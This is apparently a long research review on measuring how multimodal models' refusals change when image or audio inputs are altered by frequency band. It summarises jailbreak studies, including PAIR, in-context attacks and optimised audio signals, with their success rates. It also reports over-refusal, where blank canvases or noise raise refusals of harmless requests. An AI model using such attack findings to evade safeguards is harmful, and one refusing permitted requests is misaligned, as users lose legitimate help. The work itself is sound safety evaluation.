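Suppose a tester adds the same amount of noise energy to every wave in a natural picture. If the amplitude of the picture's waves falls as 1/f, then relative to the picture's content, the noise at frequency 32 is 32 times as large as the noise at frequency 1, and has 1,024 times the energy. A model that failed only in the high bands might have done so because the noise there was much larger relative to the picture's content.

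But the exponent varies between pictures. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* gives a range of 0.8 to 1.5 for amplitude. Over that range, the factor of 32 becomes anything from 16 to 181, and it is 64 at the typical exponent of 1.2. Testers should therefore measure the spectrum of their own pictures.

Octave bands, in which the highest frequency is twice the lowest, remove most of this imbalance. The number of waves in an octave grows as f², while the energy of each wave falls roughly as 1/f², so every octave of a natural picture holds about the same total energy. If the tester adds the same total noise energy to each octave, the noise is about equally strong relative to the picture in every octave. With the toolbox's typical exponent, the relative amplitude of the noise is still twice as large around frequency 32 as around frequency 1, rather than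 64 times as large.

Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, used noise of this kind to study object recognition. They tested seven octave bands at four noise strengths and found the strength at which accuracy fell to 50% for each band. A refusal test could likewise find the strength at which refusals of harmful requests fall by a chosen amount, so that the result doesn't depend on one arbitrary noise level.

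They also reduced the pictures to 20% of their original contrast before adding the noise. Strong noise can push pixels past black or white, and cutting those values off spreads the noise into other bands. A refusal test that copies this step has to use the low-contrast picture without noise as its baseline, because lowering the contrast may also change refusals.

### Removing a band or adding noise to it

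Removing a band tests whether the model relies on what the band contains, while adding noise tests whether interference there disrupts the model. The two tests can give opposite results. In the linear model of refusal described earlier, noise at frequency 16 swamped the refusal score because pretraining had left the weight on that frequency far too large. A removal test would miss this problem, since removing the frequency would lower the score's variance by only about 0.03.

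Removing high frequencies is generally a weak test, while removing low frequencies can make a picture unrecognisable. It makes sense to run both kinds of test and report their results separately.

Real alterations such as fog and compression span more than one band. Bucarelli and colleagues measured how much each alteration affects each band by subtracting the original picture from the altered one and calculating the energy of the difference in each band. The total energy across bands measures the size of the alteration. Most of the realistic alterations they tried were mainly low-frequency, so a test confined to fine pixel noise would miss much of what happens to users' pictures.

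As with resampled sound, the measurement should follow any resizing, since shrinking a picture can delete the top bands before they reach the model.

Eight bands are also about as many as most teams can test, so a full Fourier heat map is impractical. With 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, three replies to each, two models and eleven conditions, the test already needs 39,600 replies.

### Running the model before and after training

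The two models should receive identical files and identical text. Zhang and colleagues ran all the conditions of each comparison in a single job, because the models did not always give the same answers even at temperature zero, which is meant to make replies predictable. In three runs without an image, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 51%, 54% and 53% of the same borderline questions.

Testing each request with only one reply can produce a false effect. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026), in *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, tested 313 harmful requests on Gemma 3 4B, showing the text of each request in an image at two sizes. With one reply per request, the smaller text appeared to raise attack success by 7 points, with a p-value of 0.003. With three replies per request, the difference shrank to 1.2 points and the p-value rose to 0.36. When they sent the model the same input twice, the two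 replies received different verdicts 10% to 12% of the time.

An outside tester often has only the finished model. The attack success rate in each band is still worth knowing, but without the model from before safety fine-tuning, the tester can't tell whether fine-tuning left a weakness in some bands or pretraining had already dealt with the others.

### Calculating the gap and the change in over-refusal

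The table shows what a result might look like. The numbers are invented, and all are percentages or percentage points.

| Altered band | Attack success before → after | Gain | Coverage gap | Harmless requests refused before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 → 5 | 55 | – | 4 → 10 | +6 |
| Low | 58 → 8 | 50 | 5 | 4 → 11 | +7 |
| Middle | 56 → 26 | 30 | 25 | 5 → 10 | +5 |
| High | 25 → 5 | 20 | 35 | 6 → 34 | +28 |

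The high band has the largest coverage gap only because attack success started low there. Its real problem is over-refusal, which more refusal examples could make worse. The middle band needs attention first, since the finished model still gives a harmful answer to a quarter of the harmful requests in that band.

### Checking that the model can read the input

Subramanian and colleagues compared 14 people with 76 image-recognition networks and found that people relied on a range of frequencies about one octave wide, while the networks' range was two to four times as wide. Noise outside the human range could therefore leave a picture clear to a person but unreadable to a network, so a person's judgement is not enough to establish that a network can read the picture.

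Chen, Dawoud and colleagues ran text-recognition software on the pictures that contained writing, at the resolution each model would receive. The software got 11.5% of the characters wrong at full size and 16.2% at Gemma's resolution, so the writing stayed readable. The model under test may read better or worse than the software, so a more direct check is to ask that model to transcribe harmless text with the same layout and alteration. If the text were harmful, a refusal to transcribe it could be mistaken for a failure to read.

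In *Audio Jailbreak*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) automatically transcribed altered speech recordings and scored how closely each transcript matched the meaning of the original. Human listeners determined the lowest acceptable score, which limited how strong each alteration could be. A band test would need a separate limit for each band.

### Checking the effect of the image and the judge

Attaching any image, even a blank one, can change refusals, so the test needs a condition with no image and one with an unaltered image. A third should pass the image through the Fourier transform and back without changing any band, in case the processing itself has an effect. All the images should have the same dimensions, because Zhang and colleagues saw Qwen3-VL-8B's refusals rise by 16 points when they enlarged a blank canvas from 256 to 1,536 pixels on each side.

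Judges can make more mistakes on some conditions than on others. Chen, Kim and colleagues had one of their members label 120 replies to attack recordings without knowing the conditions. The automatic judge had called 9.5% of the harmless replies harmful and missed 13.1% of the harmful ones. The standard correction is

corrected rate = (judged rate − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

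This formula raises the attack's estimated success rate from 76.7% to about 87%. But it gives an impossible negative rate for a condition in which the judge found 5% of replies harmful. The judge's error rates evidently differed between conditions, so testers need people to label a sample of replies from every band, especially where noise garbles them.

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues checked for this in their image experiments. A person labelled 250 replies and agreed with the judge 84% of the time in one condition and 76% in another. The differences were too small to reverse their main results.

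Simple refusal detectors can inflate over-refusal figures. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) detects refusals by searching for fixed phrases, including "self-care" and "harm reduction". Helpful answers can also contain these phrases, so the paper treats its over-refusal rates as upper bounds.

On commercial services, testers can also miscount blocked requests as refusals. In one of Chen, Dawoud and colleagues' conditions, which used tiles of random noise, the logs showed that the service hosting Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned an error or an empty reply to all 313 harmful requests. The team's software recorded each one as "I'm sorry," so the model seemed to have refused them all. With other pictures, the service blocked between 1% and 42% of requests. The team could not tell why from the logs. Testers who add noise to pictures should count blocked requests separately, or they may mistake the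 effect of a service's filter for that of the model's refusal training.

### How an audio audit could have blamed the wrong band

Even with a readable input and a reliable judge, a band can look decisive for reasons unrelated to its frequency. Chen, Kim and colleagues show how this happens using 520 harmful requests in a synthetic voice. When they added a signal from a published attack on Qwen2-Audio, harmful answers rose from 0.8% to 76.7%. They then removed one band of the added signal at a time and left the speech intact.

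| Band removed (Hz) | Share of the added signal's energy (%) | Attack success after removal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–344 | 10.0 | 24 |
| 382–725 | 8.9 | 17 |
| 764–1,117 | 7.2 | 29 |
| 1,162–1,656 | 10.1 | 14 |
| 1,722–2,455 | 10.5 | 11 |
| 2,554–3,640 | 14.6 | 7 |
| 3,786–5,396 | 14.7 | 9 |
| 5,613–8,000 | 24.2 | 5 |

Removing the top band cut attack success by 71 points (95% confidence interval 67 to 75). This result does not by itself show that the model's safety training had a gap above 5,600 hertz.

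But the top band also held the most energy. The bands were equally wide on the mel scale, which follows how people hear pitch, so in hertz the top one was about seven times as wide as the bottom one. Ranking the bands by energy gives the same order as ranking them by effect, except for two swapped pairs of neighbours (rank correlation 0.95). The confidence interval was narrow, but it covered only the size of the drop, so it can't rule out energy as the cause.

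Dividing the spectrum in other ways spread the effect across more bands. With eight bands of equal width in hertz, removing any one band left attack success at 30% or less. With eight bands of equal energy, removing any one left attack success between 7% and 16%. A different judge scored these two tests, so their rates are not strictly comparable with those in the table. Still, the attack seems to have needed nearly all of its spectrum.

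The most useful control removed the same amount of energy from the same number of frequency components, but scattered them across the spectrum instead of taking them from one band. Removing a solid band did more damage than scattered removal in every case. The difference was largest at low frequencies and small at the highest, where both kinds of removal stopped nearly all attacks. The effect of removing the top band, which had looked the most special, was therefore one of the hardest to distinguish from the effect of scattered removal.

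Another control turned down the whole added signal to remove as much energy as cutting the top band does, and attack success hardly changed. This isn't a fair test of whether location matters, because the two methods change the signal by different amounts even though they remove the same energy. Removing the top band changes the signal by 49% of its overall size, while turning the whole signal down changes it by only 13%.

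One result remains unexplained. When the team used sixteen bands of equal energy, removing the band from 7,520 to 7,960 hertz had the largest effect and left attack success at 10%, although that band held only 6.5% of the energy. The team had no scattered-removal control at that resolution, so they could not say whether the effect depended on the band's frequency.

The audit measured which parts of one attack on one model were necessary. A test of refusal coverage would alter the entire recording, including the speech, but it would have the same problem with energy as the audit.

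### When to credit a band

Chen, Dawoud and colleagues propose a rule that would have prevented the mistake. They attribute a difference in attack success to one property of the picture only if no other property they measured changed too. Otherwise, they attribute it jointly to all the properties that changed. Under this rule, a difference in the top audio band can't be attributed to a single property, because the band's frequency, width and energy all differed from those of the other bands.

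The researchers' own earlier experiments had not separated the effect of picture complexity from that of harmful text. Attack success on Gemma 3 4B rose from 16% to 62% as the number of tiles in a picture increased from 1 to 4 to 12, but only the 12-tile version contained the harmful text. When they kept the text and layout fixed and filled the other nine tiles with one, three or nine different photographs, attack success barely changed, at 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4%.

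Of the 13 comparisons in the main analysis, five passed the statistical test, and only one showed an effect that could be attributed to a single property. On Qwen3-VL-8B, attack success fell by 11.9 points when each request came with a scene made for a different request. Reusing the same scenes kept the file size, number of tiles and variety of pixel values nearly constant, so the only measured property that changed was how related the scene was to the request.

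On Gemma, attack success was 41% when the surrounding tiles held sharp, unrelated photographs and 55% when the team blurred them heavily. It was 61% when the team instead scrambled the photographs by shifting the position of each wave while keeping its strength, which preserves the spectrum but destroys the scene. Losing recognisable content may therefore explain the effect of blur better than losing high frequencies. These figures come from one reply per request, though the confidence intervals for both altered versions lie entirely above the interval for sharp photographs.

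In a band test, the rule means matching the bands on the energy of the alteration, the number of waves it affects and the model's ability to read the result. If noise in a high band makes text harder to read than noise in a low band, the tester can weaken the high-band noise until the reading scores match. That may leave the energies unequal, in which case the tester can attribute a difference in refusal only to frequency and energy together.

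The rule cannot protect against properties nobody measured. Two programs that fitted the same photographs into tiles in different ways produced a 19-point difference in attack success, and none of the four properties in the study captured that difference. The researchers also adopted the rule after collecting their data, and they call for a new experiment with the rule fixed in advance.

### How many requests are enough

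Each request is tested in both the ordinary and the altered condition, so the informative requests are those whose outcome changes. Suppose a tester runs the finished model on 100 harmful requests. Noise in one band turns 12 safe answers into harmful ones and 2 harmful answers into safe ones, while the other 86 outcomes stay the same.

The exact McNemar test asks how likely so uneven a split would be if each of the 14 changes were equally likely to go either way:

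p = 2 × [C(14,0) + C(14,1) + C(14,2)] / 2¹⁴ = 2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 16,384 ≈ 0.013

C(14,2) is the number of ways to choose 2 of the 14. For a single comparison, 0.013 passes the usual threshold of 0.05, but with eight bands, the chance that at least one will pass by luck is much higher. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of bands, which gives 0.05/8 = 0.00625, and 0.013 is above that.

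Holm's method, which Chen, Dawoud and colleagues used, is slightly less strict. It applies the strictest threshold only to the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the rest. Even so, a band with a p-value of 0.013 would pass only if at least five of the other seven had already passed.

A larger sample makes an effect much easier to detect. The table assumes that noise turns 12% of answers harmful and 2% safe. The last column gives the approximate chance that a test of that size would pass the 0.00625 threshold.

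| Requests | Changes in each direction | p-value | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 and 2 | 0.013 | 38% |
| 150 | 18 and 3 | 0.0015 | 63% |
| 200 | 24 and 4 | 0.0002 | 81% |
| 300 | 36 and 6 | 0.000003 | 96% |

Detecting smaller effects takes far more requests. If the same share of answers changed but the net effect were 5 points instead of 10, an 80% chance of passing would take about 750 requests. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues calculate that their design would need 830 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point effect, even without correcting for testing several bands.

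The McNemar test uses one reply per request. When there are three replies per request in each condition, a permutation test pools the six replies to each request and randomly splits them into two groups of three. It repeats this 10,000 times to estimate how often chance alone produces a difference at least as large as the observed one.

The coverage gap compares four rates, so it needs another method. For each request, the tester can subtract the gain on the altered input from the gain on the ordinary input, then average these differences across requests. The tester can then resample the requests with replacement to get a confidence interval. This interval will usually be wider than one for a comparison of two conditions, because each request contributes the randomness of four answers.

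A band with no statistically significant effect is not necessarily safe. If 5 of 100 answers changed from refusal to compliance and 5 changed the other way, the estimated effect would be zero, but the 95% interval would still run from about −6 to +6 points. The tester should report that interval instead of declaring the band covered.

When money is short, a two-stage test is a reasonable compromise. The tester tries all eight bands on a modest set of requests, then tests the most suspicious one alone on new requests with a threshold of 0.05. With 150 new requests, the second test would confirm the 10-point effect in the table about 87% of the time. The requests have to be new because a band chosen for its unusual result will tend to look unusual again on the same requests.

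## What tests of multimodal models have found so far

A multimodal model that refuses a written request may comply when part of the request is given as a picture or a recording, and even the size of a blank image can change its answer. The evidence that these differences depend on input frequency is much weaker. Most experiments changed the kind of input or its content without controlling its frequencies, and the few that altered frequency more directly found different patterns in different models.

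### From written requests to pictures

*MMALIGNER* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals of 972 harmful requests in two forms, text alone and text with a picture that supplied part of the meaning. The requests came from MM-SafetyBench, a public test set that contains both versions.

| Model | Refused as text (%) | Refused with a picture (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 41.6 | 0.6 | 40.9 |
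| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30.4 | 4.0 | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.0 | 49.8 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.2 | 49.3 | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0 | 57.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0 | 46.9 | 22.1 |

The average fall for the first four models, whose weights are public, was 31.6 points.

These figures would mean little if the models had misinterpreted the pictures, so the researchers ran two checks. In the first, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash compared the two versions of each request, and each classified at least 97% of the harmful pairs as having the same intent. In the second, GPT-5.4-mini sorted the open models' replies that weren't refusals. On average, 92% dealt at least partly with the harmful request and 7% were off topic. For LLaVA-NeXT, though, 69% of these replies were only partial answers, so that model may have misinterpreted some requests.

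Zhang, Li and colleagues found evidence that, in the four open models, the encoder kept harmful detail but passed it on in an unfamiliar form. They recorded each model's internal state at the end of written requests and compared harmful requests that the model refused with harmless ones. They used the main difference between the two groups as a direction in the model's internal space, then pushed the model's internal state along that direction for 50 harmless requests with pictures.

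The push made the models refuse 68% to 92% of these harmless requests. An equal push in the opposite direction made them refuse at most 8%, and an equal push at right angles at most 18%. The refusal mechanism the models had learned from text therefore still worked when a picture was present, but harmful requests with pictures often failed to trigger it. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of the harmful written requests lay beyond the estimated threshold for refusal, compared with 43% of those with pictures. In LLaVA-1.5, 32% of the written requests and none of those with pictures lay beyond it. Training that moved the picture requests past the threshold raised the average refusal rate to 99% and reduced performance on ordinary tasks by less than 2%.

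The experiment did not vary frequency, and adding a picture changes far more than the input's spectrum. But its method could be adapted to test frequency. A tester could blur a harmful picture step by step and measure how far the model's internal state moves back towards the harmless side. If the state crossed the threshold while the model could still describe the picture correctly, the blur would have weakened refusal without hiding the harm. This test would need access to the model's internals, but it wouldn't depend on a judge interpreting garbled replies.

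### Noisy backgrounds and translated text

*DUAL-Bench* tests models with altered images. Each of its 1,200 main images contains a written harmful instruction, and the model is asked only to describe the image. This task is harmless, so a refusal counts as over-refusal. The best response describes the image and warns about the instruction without spreading harmful detail. A matching set of images contains harmless instructions.

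The researchers made five altered copies of every image, with the text placed on a photographic background, placed on a noisy background, rotated, shrunk, or translated. They then tested 18 models.

Before any alteration, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout each refused to describe about 70% of the harmful images, while GPT-5 refused 3%. Most alterations raised refusal rates by 5 to 12 percentage points. The refusal rates of the models that refused most often also tended to change the most. Across the alterations, refusal rates for GPT-4.1 and its smaller version varied by more than 25 percentage points.

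GPT-4.1's rise from 70% to 82% on noisy backgrounds is too large to be a sampling accident, since the standard error of the difference with 1,200 images is about 1.7 points. The researchers suggest that the model met noisy images during safety training, perhaps as examples of attacks, and learned to treat noise as a sign of danger. This guess is plausible because images that attackers have optimised often look noisy, and a model that saw noise only in harmful examples could learn to refuse it. But the researchers did not have GPT-4.1's training data to check this. Noise may also have made the writing harder for the model to read, even though they designed the alterations to keep the writing legible.

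Testing GPT-4.1 with harmless instructions on the same noisy backgrounds could help separate these explanations. If it refused those more often too, noise alone would be enough to increase refusals. If it didn't, the increase would depend on the combination of noise and harmful words.

Translation often had a larger effect than changes to the image. Qwen2.5-VL-32B directly described 80% of the harmful images in their original form but only 61% when the text was in Chinese. GPT-5-Nano's rate fell from 86% to 62% with translated text. These drops are probably due mainly to language, but translation also adds high frequencies to the image, because Chinese characters pack more strokes into the same space than Latin letters do. Giving the models the translated text as typed input would show how much of the effect remains without an image.

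None of the five alterations isolates a frequency band. Ordinary random noise covers the whole spectrum, so even a strong effect would not show which frequencies caused it. Comparing rotation with text size would be more informative, because rotating a picture leaves its frequencies the same, apart from small effects at the edges, while halving the size of the text doubles the frequencies of its strokes. If a model's refusals changed with text size but not with rotation, frequency would be a plausible cause, provided the model could still read the smaller text.

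### Blank images

A blank image has no content above zero frequency, so it can show whether refusals change without any change at higher frequencies. In the study introduced at the start, Zhang, Feng and colleagues sent each request with and without a blank white canvas. Every request in a condition came with the same file, so the image contained no information about the request.

The table shows refusals of borderline harmless requests and harmful answers to harmful ones. Each figure is a percentage of 100 requests.

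| Model | Harmless requests refused, without → with canvas | Harmful answers, without → with canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54 → 82 | 2 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38 → 37 | 4 → 7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 48 → 55 | 5 → 2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10 → 2 | 37 → 76 |
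| Pixtral 12B | 4 → 2 | 48 → 81 |

The canvas made four models much more cautious with harmless requests and had no clear effect on three others. Pixtral and LLaVA-1.5 became far less safe. With LLaVA-1.5, the canvas turned 39 acceptable responses into harmful ones and no harmful responses into acceptable ones. Without the canvas, one of these models answered a phishing request but first warned that phishing was illegal. With the canvas, it skipped the warning and gave a detailed guide.

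The extra caution affected some requests more than others. Like GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused only 2% of neutral instructions, with or without the canvas. In the repeat test that covered all ten categories, its refusal rate for harmless requests rose by 52 percentage points overall, and from 7% to 87% for questions about deception.

The researchers also ruled out some simple causes. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B on their own machines with no separate safety filter, so a hosting company's filter could not have caused its result. Longer input could not explain the result either. When they replaced the canvas with harmless filler text of about the same length in tokens, the model refused 47% to 54% of the borderline requests, compared with 73% to 86% with canvases.

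Gemini 2.5 Flash responded to the mention of an attachment instead of the image. Its refusals rose from 14% to 40% when a system message told it to respond to the text and disregard any attached file, although no file was attached. The instruction to respond to the text by itself accounted for 10 of those 26 percentage points.

#### Brightness, size and compression

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 34% of the borderline requests with a white canvas, 47% with a mid-grey one and 56% with a black one of the same size. The researchers did not analyse the canvases by frequency, but the canvases differ only in their zero-frequency component, so the 22-point difference between black and white is arguably an effect of input frequency. If a hosting service padded the canvas with a border of another shade, the resulting edge would add other frequencies and complicate this interpretation.

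Shade had little effect on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-VL-8B, and the researchers did not test it on Claude. Canvas size mattered more for Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows how many percentage points each square canvas added to the model's refusal rate, which was 51% without an image.

| Width and height in pixels | White | Grey | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | +23 | +20 | +23 |
| 512 | +26 | +33 | +26 |
| 1,024 | +31 | +36 | +33 |
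| 1,536 | +36 | +39 | +35 |

A larger white canvas drew more refusals than a smaller one. Their spectra can't explain the difference, because both canvases have the same average brightness. Larger canvases give the language model more visual tokens, from 64 for the smallest to 2,304 for the largest. The number of tokens is one possible cause, but the study leaves the question open.

Compared with blank canvases of the same size, three line drawings raised refusals of harmless requests by an average of 24 points on Claude and 25 on Flash-Lite, but lowered them by 8 on GPT-4o-mini. These changes could come from the high frequencies that the lines add or from the model recognising what is drawn. Testing a scrambled drawing with the same spectrum but no visible subject would help to separate these explanations.

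The study's most direct test of an ordinary image alteration was JPEG compression. The researchers attached a picture of a typed caption to each borderline request, then compressed the picture at a quality setting of 40. Compression lowered refusals by 1 point on Flash-Lite, 5 on GPT-4o-mini and 7 on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Flash-Lite, attaching the caption had raised refusals by 57 points, so losing some fine detail mattered far less than adding the picture. But the caption was unrelated to the request, so the result is weak evidence about compressed pictures that contain the harmful content.

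### Sound and the mel-bin claim

Harmful requests often work better as speech than as text, according to *SARSteer*, which proposes a way to strengthen refusals in audio models. *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that research on attacks is well ahead of research on defences. One defence, ALMGuard, is based on the idea that a few narrow frequency ranges matter much more than others for resisting attacks.

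Those ranges are mel bins, the frequency channels of the mel-spectrogram. With 128 bins covering 0 to 8,000 hertz, the centres of neighbouring bins are roughly 14 to 23 hertz apart at the bottom and 170 to 190 at the top, depending on the version of the mel scale.

Jin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ALMGuard*, designed a fixed pattern that a developer adds to the spectrogram of every recording. The pattern makes the model more likely to refuse harmful requests without changing its weights. To make it, they applied three kinds of attack to 50 harmful spoken requests and adjusted the pattern until the model tended to give a standard refusal.

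A pattern spread over the whole spectrogram made speech much harder for the model to understand. The team therefore limited it to selected bins, using this score for each bin f:

score(f) = safety sensitivity(f) / (speech sensitivity(f) + ε)

Safety sensitivity measures how strongly a small change in the bin affects the loss for producing the standard refusal. Speech sensitivity measures how strongly the same change affects transcription. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. For most models, the researchers kept the 48 highest-scoring bins.

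Across four audio models and six attacks, the defence cut the average attack success rate from 41.6% to 14.6%, as judged by a language model. It worked best against attacks that add a specially calculated sound. On Qwen2-Audio, it cut the success rate of one such attack from 86.4% to 3.1%, but barely reduced the rate for attacks that relied on persuasive wording, from 47.6% to 46.2%.

#### Do a few bins control refusal?

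A bin can score highly because it has little effect on transcription, so the scores do not show that a model's safety judgements depend on the chosen bins. Suppose one bin has a safety sensitivity of 2 and a speech sensitivity of 1, and another has a safety sensitivity of 1 and a speech sensitivity of 0.1. Ignoring ε, the first scores 2 and the second scores 10, although the second has half the effect on refusal.

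The team's comparison of the selected bins with all 128 suggests that selecting bins mainly protected speech understanding. The table shows results for Qwen2-Audio, with attack success averaged over three attacks.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Words transcribed wrongly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7 | 6.9 |
| Pattern in all 128 bins | 14.4 | 26.9 |
| Pattern in 48 selected bins | 16.6 | 8.7 |

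For one attack with added sound, the defence worked about as well with 16 bins as with 128. The team did not try 16 or 48 bins chosen at random, so it is unclear whether those particular bins were necessary. On Qwen2.5-Omni, small sets did not stop attacks based on wording, so the team used all 128 bins.

The highest-scoring bins overlapped considerably across the four models, which Jin and colleagues take as a sign that the models have similar built-in routes to refusal. But some of the overlap may simply be because half of the score, the speech sensitivities, came from the same speech-recognition system, Whisper, for all four models.

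Chen, Kim and colleagues later ran a small test comparing the bins ALMGuard had selected with random bins, as part of their audit of an attack on Qwen2-Audio. When they weakened the attack's signal in the selected bins, 15% of the attacks still succeeded. When they weakened it in random sets of bins with the same width and energy, between 15.0% and 18.7% succeeded. The result was inconclusive because the selected bins fell at the edge of the random range. The test also covered only the attack's signal, not ALMGuard's own pattern.

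Evidence from inside audio models makes it less likely that refusal depends directly on particular frequency bins. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the difference between harmful and harmless inputs had the greatest effect on the tendency to refuse in the middle and later layers of the language model, and little effect where the audio enters it. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a direction learned from the language model alone also worked in the full audio model, much as the text-based direction worked with pictures in the vision-language models. Frequency could still matter indirectly, because the encoder determines what reaches those later layers.

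A defence that nudges a model towards refusal may also make it refuse harmless requests. Jin and colleagues tested transcription and general conversation, and Qwen2.5-Omni's average conversation quality score fell from 7.3 to 6.0 out of 10. Those tests were not designed to catch refusals of harmless questions that sound harmful. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests 12 audio models on spoken questions of this kind.

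#### What happened when the speech itself was altered

Jin and colleagues also compared ALMGuard with three simple defences that alter the recording: adding random noise, smoothing the sound by averaging neighbouring measurements, and reducing the sampling rate from 16,000 measurements a second to 14,000 and then restoring it. Smoothing weakens high frequencies most, and the lower sampling rate removes everything above 7,000 hertz, so the results also give a rough idea of how refusal changes with frequency.

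Attacks that use a specially calculated sound are little use for testing how a model handles altered speech, because the alterations can damage that sound. On Qwen2-Audio, for example, noise cut the success of one such attack from 86.4% to 3.7%. Attacks that work through words are more informative. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites a request repeatedly until the target complies. An in-context attack puts written examples of harmful answers before the unchanged spoken request. The table gives attack success in per cent.

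| Attack and model | Original sound | Noise | Smoothing | Lower sampling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Qwen2-Audio | 45.0 | 40.4 | 40.6 | 43.9 |
| PAIR, LLaMA-Omni | 40.9 | 36.2 | 39.7 | 41.3 |
| PAIR, Lyra-Base | 10.1 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
| PAIR, Qwen2.5-Omni | 60.4 | 59.8 | 46.2 | 48.2 |
| In-context, LLaMA-Omni | 29.0 | 28.5 | 29.8 | 28.5 |
| In-context, Lyra-Base | 42.7 | 55.2 | 40.0 | 40.0 |

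Most of the differences are small, but two stand out. On Qwen2.5-Omni, both alterations that reduced high frequencies made PAIR less successful by 12 to 14 points, while noise had almost no effect. On Lyra-Base, noise made the in-context attack more successful by 12.5 points, while the other alterations slightly weakened it.

The Lyra-Base result looks most like the gap that would worry a safety team. The spoken requests were the same with and without noise, and noise raised the model's error rate in transcribing ordinary speech only from 9% to 11%, so the model could probably still understand most of the requests. Across the 520 requests, it gave about 65 more harmful answers when noise was added, an increase that is hard to attribute to chance.

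The Qwen2.5-Omni result is less clear. PAIR keeps the wordings that work on unaltered sound, so some would probably fail on a second attempt even with the sound unaltered. But that should have lowered success in all three altered conditions, and noise barely lowered it.

Neither result identifies a vulnerable frequency band. The noise covered every frequency, the researchers used only one noise strength, and each figure comes from a single run. They also didn't test the models before safety training, as they had no reason to. Lyra-Base may already have been more compliant with noisy speech before that training, in which case the rise would not measure a gap in what the training covered.

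### Does the unevenness follow frequency?

Similar alterations have so far affected refusal differently across models. Noise made GPT-4.1 more likely to refuse and Lyra-Base more likely to comply. A darker canvas raised refusals on Flash-Lite but not on GPT-4o-mini. If refusal training left the same frequency bands uncovered in most models, similar alterations should weaken most of them in similar ways, so these results do not support a general rule that refusal fails at high frequencies, or at low ones. The models differ in many respects, however, and any one of them could still have a frequency pattern.

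Changing the frequencies in an image can affect what vision-language models write about it. In *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) changed middle frequencies to make image captions worse and high frequencies to alter the models' judgements of whether pictures were real. They did not test refusal. Robust-VLGuard, a safety dataset for training with noisy images, combines noise with refusal, but random noise covers all frequencies.

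Developers can best fill this gap because they have their models from before safety fine-tuning. A system card, the document on capabilities and safety that developers publish with a model, could report how often the model refuses the same harmful and harmless requests when the inputs are clean, blurred or noisy, both before and after that training. A single "robustness" average would not be enough, because a rise in refusals under noise could cancel out a fall under blur.

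Results for one model may also not hold for the next version. A blank canvas raised refusals of harmless requests by 8 points on Qwen2-VL, 1 on Qwen2.5-VL and 28 on Qwen3-VL. For now, a tester has better evidence to expect trouble from an attached image, a different image size or a translation than from any particular frequency band. Testing those conditions alongside the bands would show whether a weak band is unusual or just another irrelevant change that affects refusals.

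## Choosing augmentations that transfer

Augmentation protects an image classifier best against alterations that resemble the ones in its training data. Mixtures of many operations usually transfer further than noise or blur alone, but their benefit also shrinks on unfamiliar alterations. It is unclear whether covering the whole frequency spectrum helps beyond adding variety, because the tests of the main methods did not separate the two. The experiments measured recognition and question answering, not refusal, so they can help a safety team choose which augmentations to try but can't show that those augmentations will work for refusal.

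### Noise training that did not transfer

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained networks to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, using a different image distortion for each network. The networks beat human observers by a large margin on the distortions they had trained on. They did not always transfer to similar distortions. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise brightens or darkens every pixel by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise did no better than chance (6.25%) on uniform noise.

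Adding more distortions to the training data did not solve the problem. The researchers trained two more networks, each on every distortion except one of these two kinds of noise. Both networks did well on all eight image types in their training data, but they identified only 11% to 14% of pictures with the missing noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

Differences in frequency are unlikely to explain this failure, because both kinds of noise change each pixel independently and so spread their energy almost evenly across the spectrum. If refusal training behaved the same way, a team could cover every frequency band with one kind of noise and still leave a gap for another kind with nearly the same spectrum.

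Training on one kind of noise does sometimes help with another. Yin and colleagues' classifier became much better at recognising pictures with shot noise after training on Gaussian noise. Both kinds shift pixel values by varying amounts, whereas salt-and-pepper noise replaces some pixels outright. Geirhos and colleagues also made their test harsh by converting pictures to greyscale and cutting their contrast to 30% before adding uniform noise.

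### Measuring how similar two alterations are

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) presents a way to predict when augmentation will help. Classifiers trained on shifted and rotated pictures also became better at recognising pictures with motion blur, although blur was not one of the augmentations. The training method overlaid several shifted copies of a picture, which made it look blurred. Classifiers trained on colour changes did not improve on motion blur.

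To measure such similarities, they passed pictures through an ordinary classifier and recorded the features in its last hidden layer. They represented each alteration t by the average change it caused:

f(t) = average over pictures x of [features of t(x) − features of x]

The distance between an augmentation method and a test corruption is then

distance = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖f(a) − f(c)‖

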